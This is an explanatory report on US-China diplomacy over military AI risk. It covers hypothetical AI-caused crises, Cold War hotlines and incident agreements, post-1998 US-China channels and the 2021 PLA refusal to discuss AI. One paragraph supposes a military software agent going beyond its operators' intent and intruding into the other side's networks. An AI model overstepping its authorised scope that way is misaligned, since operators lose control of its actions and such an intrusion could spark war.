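# US-China talks on military AI risk: the 2021 refusal, the later dialogues and the prospects for incident channels

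## How military AI could cause a crisis, and who would have to talk

The United States and China are both putting artificial intelligence into their armed forces. Since 2021, American officials have tried, with long interruptions, to get the Chinese military to discuss what happens when such a system goes wrong. They are concerned that an error could start a war. For example, a Chinese early-warning system that uses AI to interpret sensor data might wrongly report that US forces are launching a surprise attack, and Chinese commanders might start a war by ordering a counterattack.

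The example comes from *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It is hypothetical, and Allen names no Chinese system that has failed in this way. Allen had earlier directed strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and the same commentary disclosed that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had twice refused to put military AI risk on an agenda. Allen argues that careful American engineering cannot remove the risk, because even if the Pentagon made its own systems perfectly safe, it would still be exposed to failures in someone else's. Machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, fails in ways that militaries have little practice in preventing.

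Beijing has described the danger in similar terms. A 2021 Chinese position paper on military AI warned of strategic miscalculation and "escalation of conflicts" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

### From a failure to a crisis

A false warning does the most damage when the response has to be quick, and China appears to be moving towards a nuclear posture that requires a quick response. In an early-warning counterstrike, the PLA would retaliate after sensors detected incoming missiles but before the first warhead landed. That leaves at most the missiles' flight time, which is roughly half an hour for an intercontinental missile. The usual guard against error is to wait until two physically different kinds of sensor independently report the same attack, such as a satellite that detects the heat of the launch and a radar that tracks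 the missile. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Chinese interest in fusing data from different sensors, together with optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, undermines that guard. Once a program has merged the satellite and radar data into a single verdict, the officer on duty can no longer compare two separate reports. Jamestown Foundation also expects the PLA's emphasis on reaction speed to produce more false positives, in peacetime as well as in war.

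Jamestown Foundation also thinks it unlikely that China would automate the retaliation itself, in which case a person would still decide whether to launch after an alarm. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when, as Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* recounts, successive alarms indicated that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles. Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false. No modern AI was involved, but the system was new and Petrov did not fully trust it. An officer who has been assured that AI has already filtered out the false alarms has less reason to doubt the equipment.

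The same time pressure exists well below the nuclear level. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points to the Taiwan Strait, the South China Sea and the Korean Peninsula, where governments already have to detect activity quickly and decide under uncertainty whether to respond. Faster warning may help them, but it may also leave them less time to interpret what they see and consult others. This concern applies as much to American systems as to Chinese ones. The American Maven Smart System, for example, fuses sensor data and detects and tracks objects for commanders.

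An uncrewed vehicle can also start a crisis through its physical actions, if its software misjudges a position or misidentifies an object and it crosses a boundary, closes on a warship or fires. Chinese officials had considered this risk by 2019, when Allen, quoted in The Verge Today, described an anonymous Chinese official's specific scenario of "unintentional escalation related to the use of a drone". Part of the worry was that international norms for how countries communicate would fall behind the technology. A pilot or a ship's captain can answer a radio call and explain a strange manoeuvre, but a call to an uncrewed craft may reach nobody who knows what it is doing. The other side may also be readier to shoot it down, since no one aboard would die, and its owner would then have to decide how strongly to retaliate for the loss of a machine.

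A third route to a crisis is through software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. An agent that a military uses to probe or defend networks could go further than its operators intended and enter the other side's systems. PLA doctrine makes such an intrusion look worse. According to *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), testimony to a US congressional commission, the central Chinese idea is that the networks that give American forces their strength also make them vulnerable. If the PLA can attack the connections between American ships, it need not fight ship against ship. An American officer who finds Chinese code inside a command network therefore has reason to suspect that a war has started.

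Outsiders can't easily judge how close the PLA is to fielding such systems. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and finds that it was pursuing AI for command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, which together cover all three routes. These requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but they give little indication of which systems its units have or how often those systems fail.

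### Malfunction or intent

An AI incident occurs when an AI system does something its operator did not intend and harms, or may seem to threaten, another state. The other state cannot observe the operator's intention. If a drone turned towards a destroyer, for example, a navigation fault and a hostile order would produce the same track on the destroyer's radar, so the captain would have to rely on which explanation seemed more likely beforehand. That would probably be a fault in a quiet month, but a hostile order during a blockade of Taiwan.

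The owner's claim that an attack was a malfunction would be of limited help. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same, at least for the first few hours, and one that had not might be unable to prove it, since its own engineers may need days to work out why the system acted as it did. The Pentagon also has little information against which to check a Chinese explanation. Allen wrote that the United States knows very little about how the PLA tests its AI or what procedures it has for preventing accidents.

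The positions are reversed when a warning is false. The accused side knows it has launched nothing, but it may not know that the other side's screens show an attack.

### Who speaks for whom

On the American side, all the departments involved answer to the president. The Pentagon runs the forces and holds the talks with the PLA, while the State Department handles diplomacy with the Chinese foreign ministry. The White House's National Security Council is supposed to settle differences between departments before the president decides. If the State Department makes a promise about military conduct, the president can make the Pentagon keep it.

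The Treasury has also been involved since 2026 and has done most of the public talking on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the Beijing summit in May that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In September he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent, rather than anyone from the Pentagon, announced that the two presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent's counterpart in the September talks was He Lifeng, a vice premier who mainly handles the economy, and neither man commands any forces.

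It matters which Chinese institution joins the talks, because the PLA belongs to the Communist Party and takes its orders from the Party's Central Military Commission. The foreign ministry is part of the government, so it has no authority over the PLA and cannot commit it to anything. As Allen pointed out, this makes it a poor match for the State Department. Despite its name, the defence ministry does not command troops either. It speaks for the PLA in public and deals with foreign militaries. Only Xi has authority over both the military and the government, as leader of the Party, the state and the Central Military Commission.

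The Chinese record of the September 2026 summit in Washington follows the same division. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI Dialogue between the governments and a bilateral channel for AI incidents as the seventh of eight numbered results. A separate paragraph after the list describes an agreement between "the Chinese and U.S. militaries" to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel but uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements do not settle who would staff the channel. It is therefore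 an open question whether a PLA officer would ever take part.

Xi could presumably bind the PLA to a commitment on military AI, which the foreign ministry cannot do. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the key was to take concrete action on what the two leaders had agreed, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and both the Chinese defence ministry and the Chinese navy presented their own meetings with the Americans that month as carrying out the leaders' consensus. It is less clear whether Xi has made a commitment on military AI. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump", 2026), he calls for AI to remain under human control but does not refer to military operations. The four officials it names as present hold Party, foreign-policy and economic posts,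 but the list ends with "and others", so a military officer may also have been there.

### The existing military forums

The two militaries hold several regular meetings of their own. At the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, Pentagon and PLA officials at the deputy assistant secretary level discuss defence policy in general. The two sides could add AI to the agenda if both agreed.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998 has the narrower purpose of keeping ships and aircraft from colliding or provoking each other. According to the Chinese navy's summary in Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026), officers met in Shanghai in November 2026 to discuss current safety at sea and in the air. They also reviewed how the two sides had applied their rules of behaviour for encounters during the past year, and agreed an agenda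 for 2027. These routine meetings would be a natural place to discuss a drone's odd behaviour months later, but would be no use during the incident itself.

The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group deals with communication during a crisis. At its meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia and a senior colonel from the PLA's Office of International Military Cooperation discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). A bilingual statement from China's Ministry of National Defense, *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), counts it as the group's fourth meeting and gives its aim as avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither account mentions AI, although the group seems to be the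 forum most relevant to a crisis caused by military AI.

The two countries' defence chiefs also have direct contacts at a higher level than these meetings, but those contacts depend on political relations. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) reports that the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and the Chinese defence minister spoke in April 2024 as military talks reopened. By November the Chinese minister was declining to meet Austin, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024).

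### Confidence-building and arms control

All three routes risk inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side mistakes the other's action for an attack. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their forces, such as promising to give notice of missile tests. Another example is a hotline, a permanent direct link between two governments or militaries for use in a crisis.

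Arms control caps or bans weapons, or restricts what a state may do with them, and usually includes some means of checking compliance. Lonergan does not count the September 2026 agreements as arms control because they do not restrain AI development, alter the balance of AI power, or provide for verification or enforcement. That helps explain why both governments could accept them. Trump agreed to the alert system but voiced reluctance to add new guardrails that might endanger the United States' lead, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A communication channel takes no capability away from either side. However, either side can stop answering without breaking a binding obligation, and a channel would not prevent a war that one side wanted.

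In 2024 the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This pledge resembles arms control because it limits what a machine may do, but it is a political statement, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to check whether it is true.

### Main events, 2021 to 2026

- **March 2021:** The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advises the Pentagon to discuss AI and crisis stability with the PLA.
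- **September 2021:** The Pentagon and the PLA hold the 16th Defense Policy Coordination Talks.
- **December 2021:** China publishes its position paper on military AI.
- **2022:** Allen discloses the PLA's refusals. In August China suspends several military dialogues.
- **November 2023:** The two presidents agree to resume military talks.
- **April 2024:** The defence chiefs speak.
- **May 2024:** Officials of the two governments meet in Geneva to discuss AI.
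- **November 2024:** The presidents affirm human control over nuclear use. The Chinese defence minister declines to meet Austin.
- **May 2026:** Bessent announces a planned AI safety protocol at the Beijing summit.
- **September 2026:** The governments agree on the AI Dialogue and the AI incident channel, and the militaries agree to conclude a crisis memorandum.
- **November 2026:** The crisis working group meets in Washington and the MMCA session takes place in Shanghai. Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

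## Hotlines and incident agreements before AI, 1963 to 2020

The United States had been setting up channels for military accidents for six decades before it agreed on one for AI with China. It set up the first with the Soviet Union after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and began setting up channels with China in 1998. The results were mixed, but the channels that officials used constantly for routine business generally worked best.

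### The Moscow-Washington hotline

Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963, on the Federation of American Scientists website), each government had to keep its end of the Moscow-Washington hotline working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The link was a teleprinter, although films usually show a red telephone. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) explains that the planners first considered a telephone but feared hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslation. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other.

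The hotline's first serious use came in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and both superpowers had warships in the Mediterranean. Neither the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, nor President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, although Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran on 23 May had made fighting likely. Kosygin sent the first substantive message on 5 June, about six hours after the war began. By 10 June the two leaders had exchanged 20 messages, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

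The hotline was most useful on 8 June 1967. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the American naval ship USS Liberty off the Egyptian coast, in what Israel called an error. The US Sixth Fleet launched aircraft to defend the ship, and Soviet or Egyptian observers could have taken them for an American intervention in the war. According to documents in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, Johnson approved a message at 11:00 a.m. Washington time explaining that the aircraft were on their way only to investigate. American operators sent it at 11:17, and the Soviet terminal had it by 11:24. At 12:20 p.m. Kosygin replied that Moscow had already passed the information to Egypt's president. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow commented that avoiding such misreadings was one reason for having the link.

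Johnson's message was not quite accurate. At 9:39 that morning the fleet's commander had authorised the pilots to use force, "including destruction", to protect the Liberty, so the flight had been less harmless than the message suggested. He had also recalled the aircraft at 10:40, 37 minutes before the White House explained their flight. These errors had no consequences, but a leader who explains an incident during it will often get details wrong, and a suspicious reader may take the errors for lies.

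Two days later, as Israeli forces advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the same link to threaten that the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military", unless Israel stopped. Soviet operators sent the message at 8:48 a.m. Washington time, according to the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. Johnson had a translation at 9:05, and the American reply left at 9:39. The 51-minute turnaround was very fast for 1967, but longer than an intercontinental missile's flight. Simon and Simon credit the peaceful outcome mainly to level-headed decisions in Washington, which issued no counter-threat.

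They also find that the hotline was faster than the governments using it. On 6 June a Soviet message went out about ten hours after the leadership decided on it, and in the meantime the two countries' ambassadors at the United Nations reached a deadlock. On 10 June Moscow told a KGB officer in Washington to sound out an American official over lunch about how the United States would respond to Soviet intervention. By the time they met, the leaders had settled the matter by teleprinter.

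### A duty to report accidents

The hotline memorandum let each leader decide when to write. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that some events would require notice. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* reproduces the full text. Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Article 3 requires notice if a side's missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. Article 4 requires advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond national territory toward the other side. Urgent messages were to go mainly over the hotline.

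The first two of these duties apply only where the event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war", and the government that had the accident makes that judgement. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983, which Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed, seems to be the kind of event Article 3 was meant to cover, but there is no public record of a Soviet message to Washington about it. Moscow could have argued that an alarm its own officer had rejected created no risk. Reporting it would also have revealed to the Americans that the Soviet warning system was unreliable. It is not clear that the Americans were more forthcoming. In November 1979 a training tape filled US warning screens with simulated Soviet missiles, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain after the news had appeared in the press.

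Launch notices fared much better. They reveal little that the other side's satellites wouldn't detect, sending one doesn't require admitting a mistake, and the sender knows well in advance when one is due.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Collisions and close passes between American and Soviet ships and aircraft led the United States to propose talks in 1968. The Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists the agreement's terms, which require ships to keep well clear of each other to avoid collision and not to hinder the other side's formations. The agreement also bans simulated attacks and shining searchlights on the other ship's bridge. According to FAS, naval attachés in the two capitals pass on information about incidents,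 and delegations meet every year to review them.

In the Incidents at Sea negotiations, the Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance for ships and aircraft, while the Americans wanted general rules of good seamanship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, the agreement was possible only because Moscow dropped its demand in return for a promise that the issue could be raised again. Russian officials were still raising it in 2017.

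The annual meeting proved the most valuable part of the agreement. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how it nearly lapsed in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy alleged six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April, all around the USS Harlan County, which was watching anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed that month. The navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then call the agreement breached, and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went, complained about the Harlan County incidents, and declined the lavish hospitality offered outside the capital.

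In 1983 the navy secretary, John Lehman, told reporters that the agreement had "worked very well". He said that when the Americans saw a pattern of Soviet harassment, they raised it at the next annual meeting and it stopped. The Americans in turn had changed the way their fighters approached Soviet bombers. This is testimony rather than a count of incidents, but Lehman was a hawk in a hawkish administration and had little reason to exaggerate the success of an arrangement with Moscow. The two countries had signed their first nuclear arms limits at the same summit as the agreement, so a general thaw in relations could have caused any fall in incidents during the early 1970s, but it does not explain good results in 1983, when relations were about as bad as they had been since the Cuban missile crisis.

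The agreement could do little when a government wanted a confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow rejected the American claim to a right of passage through its territorial waters. Russian pilots presumably knew the rules in April 2016, when attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, and in November 2017, when a fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft.

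### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner wanted a standing body where American and Soviet officials would watch for nuclear incidents and discuss doctrine. On 15 September 1987, the two governments agreed to a narrower arrangement, a pair of offices that exchange the notices that treaties require. The American office is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. A protocol filed with the United Nations moved the missile-launch notices of the 1971 and 1972 agreements onto this link.

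*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how staff in Washington watch the line around the clock, translate incoming messages and pass them to the agencies concerned. They test the link with their counterparts at the other end every two hours. The centres exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year and later more than 25,000 under New START alone, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons. The exchanges continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

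An office with this much practice can also handle unexpected events. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised the alert level of its forces, and the military link in the Pentagon was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through the centre saying the alert was "not directed at Russia".

Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with the Norwegian rocket of January 1995. Norwegian scientists had told the Russian foreign ministry that they would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. The warning radar crews knew nothing about it, and for several minutes President Boris Yeltsin and the military leadership considered whether to activate the briefcases that control Russia's nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice through the Russian centre, which sits inside the defence ministry, would have reached the right people.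 That seems likely, but nobody can test it, and Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, is not a neutral judge of the centres. She and Zhukov concede there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented escalation. Still, the 1995 failure should worry anyone planning a channel to China, where the foreign ministry and the military also report separately.

The centres were used much less for cyber incidents. From 2013 the United States and Russia could use them to send notices about malicious activity in their networks. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election, and Washington later used a related procedure to tell European partners whom it blamed for the SolarWinds intrusion. Between 2017 and 2022 the American centre handled 26 cyber notifications, compared with nearly 12,900 under New START, according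 to Gottemoeller and Zhukov. A missile treaty specifies exactly which events officers must report, whereas someone has to decide whether a cyber incident is worth reporting. The 2016 warning also accused Russia of deliberate interference, which Russia denied.

### The 1998 agreement with China and the EP-3 collision

The MMCA, the maritime safety agreement of January 1998, provided for annual meetings on the US-Soviet model, but it set no rules for how ships' captains and pilots should behave and did not create an emergency hotline.

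Its first major test came on 1 April 2001, when a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese naval F-8 fighter collided over the South China Sea shortly after 9 a.m. Chinese time. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The collision left the EP-3 with one propeller unusable, another damaged and no airspeed reading. Within about half an hour it landed without permission at a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan, where Chinese soldiers detained its crew of 24.

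Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador in Beijing and a retired admiral who had commanded all US forces in the Pacific, tried to reach the foreign ministry as soon as he heard of the collision. ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an oral history from an American diplomatic association, puts the attempt at about 8 a.m., which must be at least an hour too early. In that account, there was "no one home" at the ministry, apparently nobody in the senior leadership was available, and there was no equivalent of the State Department's 24-hour operations centre. US officials told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that it took Prueher almost half a day to find someone to talk to.

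Prueher's own account differs slightly. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I*, he recalls that the ministry was not accepting calls from the Americans. A duty officer would have solved the problem if the office was empty, but more staff and better equipment would not have helped if officials were there and chose not to answer. Both explanations may be true of that morning, since a junior official with no instructions has good reason not to answer. The second fits later events better. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call that the Pentagon had requested.

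Once the two governments were talking, they disputed the cause of the collision, whether Washington would apologise, and whether China could inspect the aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). China held the crew for 11 days. The impasse ended with a letter of 11 April, *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001* (2001), in which Prueher told the Chinese people and the pilot's family that the Americans were "very sorry for their loss". The letter did not accept blame, but Beijing could present it at home as an apology.

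The MMCA contributed nothing during those 11 days. Haenle (2021) writes in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* that direct intervention by the top leadership ended the crisis. Haenle, who later handled China policy at the White House, adds that the officials at either end of such channels often lack the authority to negotiate for their governments.

### The telephone link and the rules of 2014 and 2015

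In 2008 the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry opened a Defence Telephone Link, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April. In practice the two sides arranged calls in advance, so the link suited planned conversations between ministers better than emergencies. It also connected the Pentagon to a ministry that commands no troops.

In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded and harassed the USNS Impeccable, an American ocean surveillance ship, south of Hainan. Haenle, then on the National Security Council staff, recalls that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped resolve the incident. He argues that such successes rarely make the news, so the public record makes direct contact look less successful than it is. His argument is reasonable but hard to check.

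The two defence ministries did not agree on rules of behaviour until November 2014, three months after a Chinese fighter flew within about 30 feet of a US Navy patrol aircraft east of Hainan. They signed two memoranda that month. In the first, each agreed to notify the other of major military activities, beginning with new policy and strategy documents and invitations to observe exercises. The second set rules for encounters between ships, drawn largely from the existing international collision regulations and from a voluntary code that Pacific navies had adopted that spring. It also provided for an annual assessment, under the MMCA, of the past year's incidents, as Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* explains.

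In September 2015 the two sides added an annex to each memorandum. The annex to the notification memorandum explained how to use the telephone link to notify the other side in a crisis. The second annex extended the rules of behaviour to encounters between aircraft. Under it, pilots should keep a safe separation and aircrew should refrain from rude gestures. It gives no figure for the separation, so it leaves open the question of fixed distances, which the Soviets and Americans had also argued over without settling.

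None of these understandings was binding. Eurasia Review calls them ambiguous and voluntary, and one Chinese scholar quoted by Haenle thought them "rudimentary" compared with those of the Cold War.

### The underwater drone, December 2016

By late 2016 the two militaries had a telephone link, rules for ships and aircraft, and an annual review. On 15 December the USNS Bowditch, an unarmed American survey ship, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. The gliders are small uncrewed craft that measure temperature, salinity and other properties of the water. A Chinese navy rescue ship that had been following the Bowditch came within about 500 yards, lowered a boat and took one of the gliders.

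The two ships were in radio contact throughout. The Bowditch asked for its glider back, and the Chinese crew acknowledged the message, ignored the request and sailed away. On 16 December the Pentagon publicly demanded the glider's return, calling it the sovereign property of the United States. The next day the Chinese defence ministry said its ship had picked up an unidentified device to protect the safety of navigation, and that China would hand it back in an appropriate manner. The Pentagon announced that it had reached an understanding with the Chinese authorities through direct engagement, but did not say which channel it had used. On 20 December a Chinese ship returned the glider to the destroyer USS Mustin, near where it had been seized.

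This took five days, against 11 for the EP-3, but the stakes were much lower because nobody had died and China held no prisoners. The Chinese explanation is hard to believe, since the Bowditch was within sight and asking for its property over the radio. Being able to talk on the spot was not enough, because either the Chinese captain had no authority to give the glider back or he had orders to take it. The 2014 rules were of little use, because they dealt with how ships should manoeuvre around each other and did not clearly cover one navy taking another's uncrewed craft from the water.

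### Did encounters become safer?

The public figures do not allow a comparison of encounters before and after 2014. In 2018 the US Navy said it had records of 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters with Chinese forces since 2016. There is no published count using the same definition for the years before 2014, and the navy alone decides what counts as unsafe. Individual cases are evidence against any claim that the agreements succeeded. In May 2016, eight months after the air annex, two Chinese fighters came within about 50 feet of another EP-3. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer passed within 45 yards of the USS Decatur near a Chinese-held reef.

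The Pentagon reported in October 2023 that it had documented more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. That is over 90 a year, compared with fewer than 18 a year before. The rules were the same in both periods, so something else must have caused the increase, most plausibly a change in orders or in the number of flights on each side. By the same reasoning, the agreements deserve little credit for the lower numbers in the earlier years.

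The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar interest in making the rules work because each navy followed the other around the world. By contrast, for more than a decade after 1998, American ships and aircraft watched the Chinese coast while China sent hardly any to watch the American coast.

### The objection that rules make surveillance safer

China's main objection to such rules follows from this imbalance. The EP-3 was flying in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore in which a coastal state controls fishing and minerals. Washington holds that foreign militaries may operate there freely, while Beijing considers close surveillance of its coast a hostile act. After the collision, President Jiang Zemin called on the United States to stop sending surveillance missions so close to China, according to another Los Angeles Times (2001) report.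 In this view, the flights themselves are the danger, and a rule that makes interceptions safer helps the flights continue by making them less risky. A Chinese officer who negotiates the details has also partly accepted that the Americans may be there. Haenle reports that some Chinese scholars regard operational talks as an unwelcome endorsement of US operations. Some go further and see uncertainty as useful, since an American commander who can't predict what a Chinese pilot will do may stay farther away.

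The United States replies that the flights are lawful and will continue regardless, so the only open question is whether they are conducted safely. To address the worry about endorsement, the 2014 memorandum also states that it does not prejudice either side's policy on military activities in the exclusive economic zone.

Events since 2001 mostly support the American side of this argument. The collision was about as damaging as an encounter short of combat could be, with one man dead, 24 detained and a secret aircraft in Chinese hands, yet the United States resumed its flights off China within about five weeks. The risk of a near miss is therefore unlikely to deter such flights. The imbalance in surveillance has also shrunk. In 2014 China sent a surveillance ship to watch American-led naval exercises off Hawaii, and the United States accepted that the ship had a right to be there. But the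 Chinese objection is partly right, because safer encounters benefit whichever side conducts more surveillance near the other.

Some Americans also opposed such rules. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* summarises an argument that a Soviet-style agreement would give the Chinese navy a status it had not earned, and that the two countries' readings of the law of the sea "cannot be reconciled". The point about status is now weaker than the legal one, because the Chinese navy operates far from home.

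### What the working channels had in common

Gottemoeller and Zhukov say that governments need someone to pick up a message sent through a channel like the risk reduction centres and pass it quickly to the responsible agencies. In 2001, nobody picked up Prueher's calls. The office that received the Norwegian notice did not pass it to the one watching the radar.

A fourth condition is that the officer on duty must have the authority to answer without first asking a superior. Agreed formats make this possible. When two governments have settled in advance what a launch notice contains, sending it is a clerical task, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe such notices as "in essence preauthorized". The hotline needed no formats because the leaders wrote the messages themselves, but this also meant that using it required the attention of a president or a premier.

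Routine use of a channel keeps its posts staffed and its equipment working, and it makes a message during a crisis less unusual. Regular meetings are also harder to cancel when both sides need them to raise their own complaints, as Cifrino saw in 1980. China, however, has repeatedly cut military contacts to show displeasure, including during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996 and after the EP-3 collision. By Haenle's count, the number of US-China military exchanges fell from 41 in 2014 to fewer than 20 a year under Donald Trump's first administration.

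Gottemoeller and Zhukov doubt that Beijing will readily accept routine messages sent without supervision from above. But China already has some practice with routine exchanges. Under agreements from 1996 and 1997, it exchanges data on forces near its borders with Russia and three Central Asian states, and accepts inspections there. China and Russia have also agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches.

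## The 2021 defence talks and the evidence that China refused to discuss AI

In March 2021 an American commission called for official talks with China about AI and the risk of war. Pentagon and PLA officials held formal talks that September. In the spring of 2022 Gregory Allen disclosed that the PLA had twice kept military AI off an agenda. This sequence suggests that China may have refused to discuss military AI at the September 2021 talks, but Allen gave no date, and no participant in those talks seems to have said publicly that it did.

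### What the commission recommended

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, recommended that the government "discuss AI's impact on crisis stability" with Russia in an existing forum, the Strategic Security Dialogue, and "create an equivalent meaningful dialogue with China". A crisis is stable when neither side thinks it has to strike first.

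In his CSIS commentary, Allen describes the commission's recommendation as advice to the Pentagon to raise the matter with the Chinese military, but the commission proposed a broader dialogue. Several American departments take part in the dialogue with Russia, and the Chinese version was to include "the relevant military, diplomatic, and security officials from both sides". A PLA officer who keeps AI off the agenda of a defence meeting has therefore not turned down a strategic dialogue between the two governments, and probably has no authority to accept one either.

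The commission also suggested that the Americans explain how unsafe systems could cause inadvertent escalation, press for rigorous testing, and ask where each side thought a conventional conflict might escalate quickly. If that went well, a permanent dialogue on confidence-building measures for AI weapons might follow. Separately, the commission wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from China and Russia.

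According to the commission, China had resisted a strategic dialogue for nearly a decade, but over the previous year there had been "increasing evidence" that it wanted formal talks on military AI. The evidence, given in a footnote, was that Chinese experts had taken an active part in unofficial meetings with American experts. Allen also cites a 2020 New York Times article by Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, who wrote that the two countries would almost certainly need more rules on AI, space and cyberspace, but neither the article nor the meetings committed the PLA to anything.

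### The dispute over Austin's counterpart

At the time, the Pentagon was having trouble arranging any senior conversation with China. On 21 May 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had refused to let Lloyd Austin, US defence secretary since January, speak to General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. Its sources were three unnamed US officials, according to Global Times (2021), a Communist Party newspaper. American defence officials gave a similar account in Reuters' *Pentagon chief unable to talk to Chinese military leaders despite repeated attempts* (2021).

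The Financial Times reported three refusals. According to the South China Morning Post, Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said the department wanted a dialogue but did not confirm the refusals. Asia Times (2021) noted that nobody had denied them either. The failure to talk is therefore well documented, but the exact count depends on anonymous officials.

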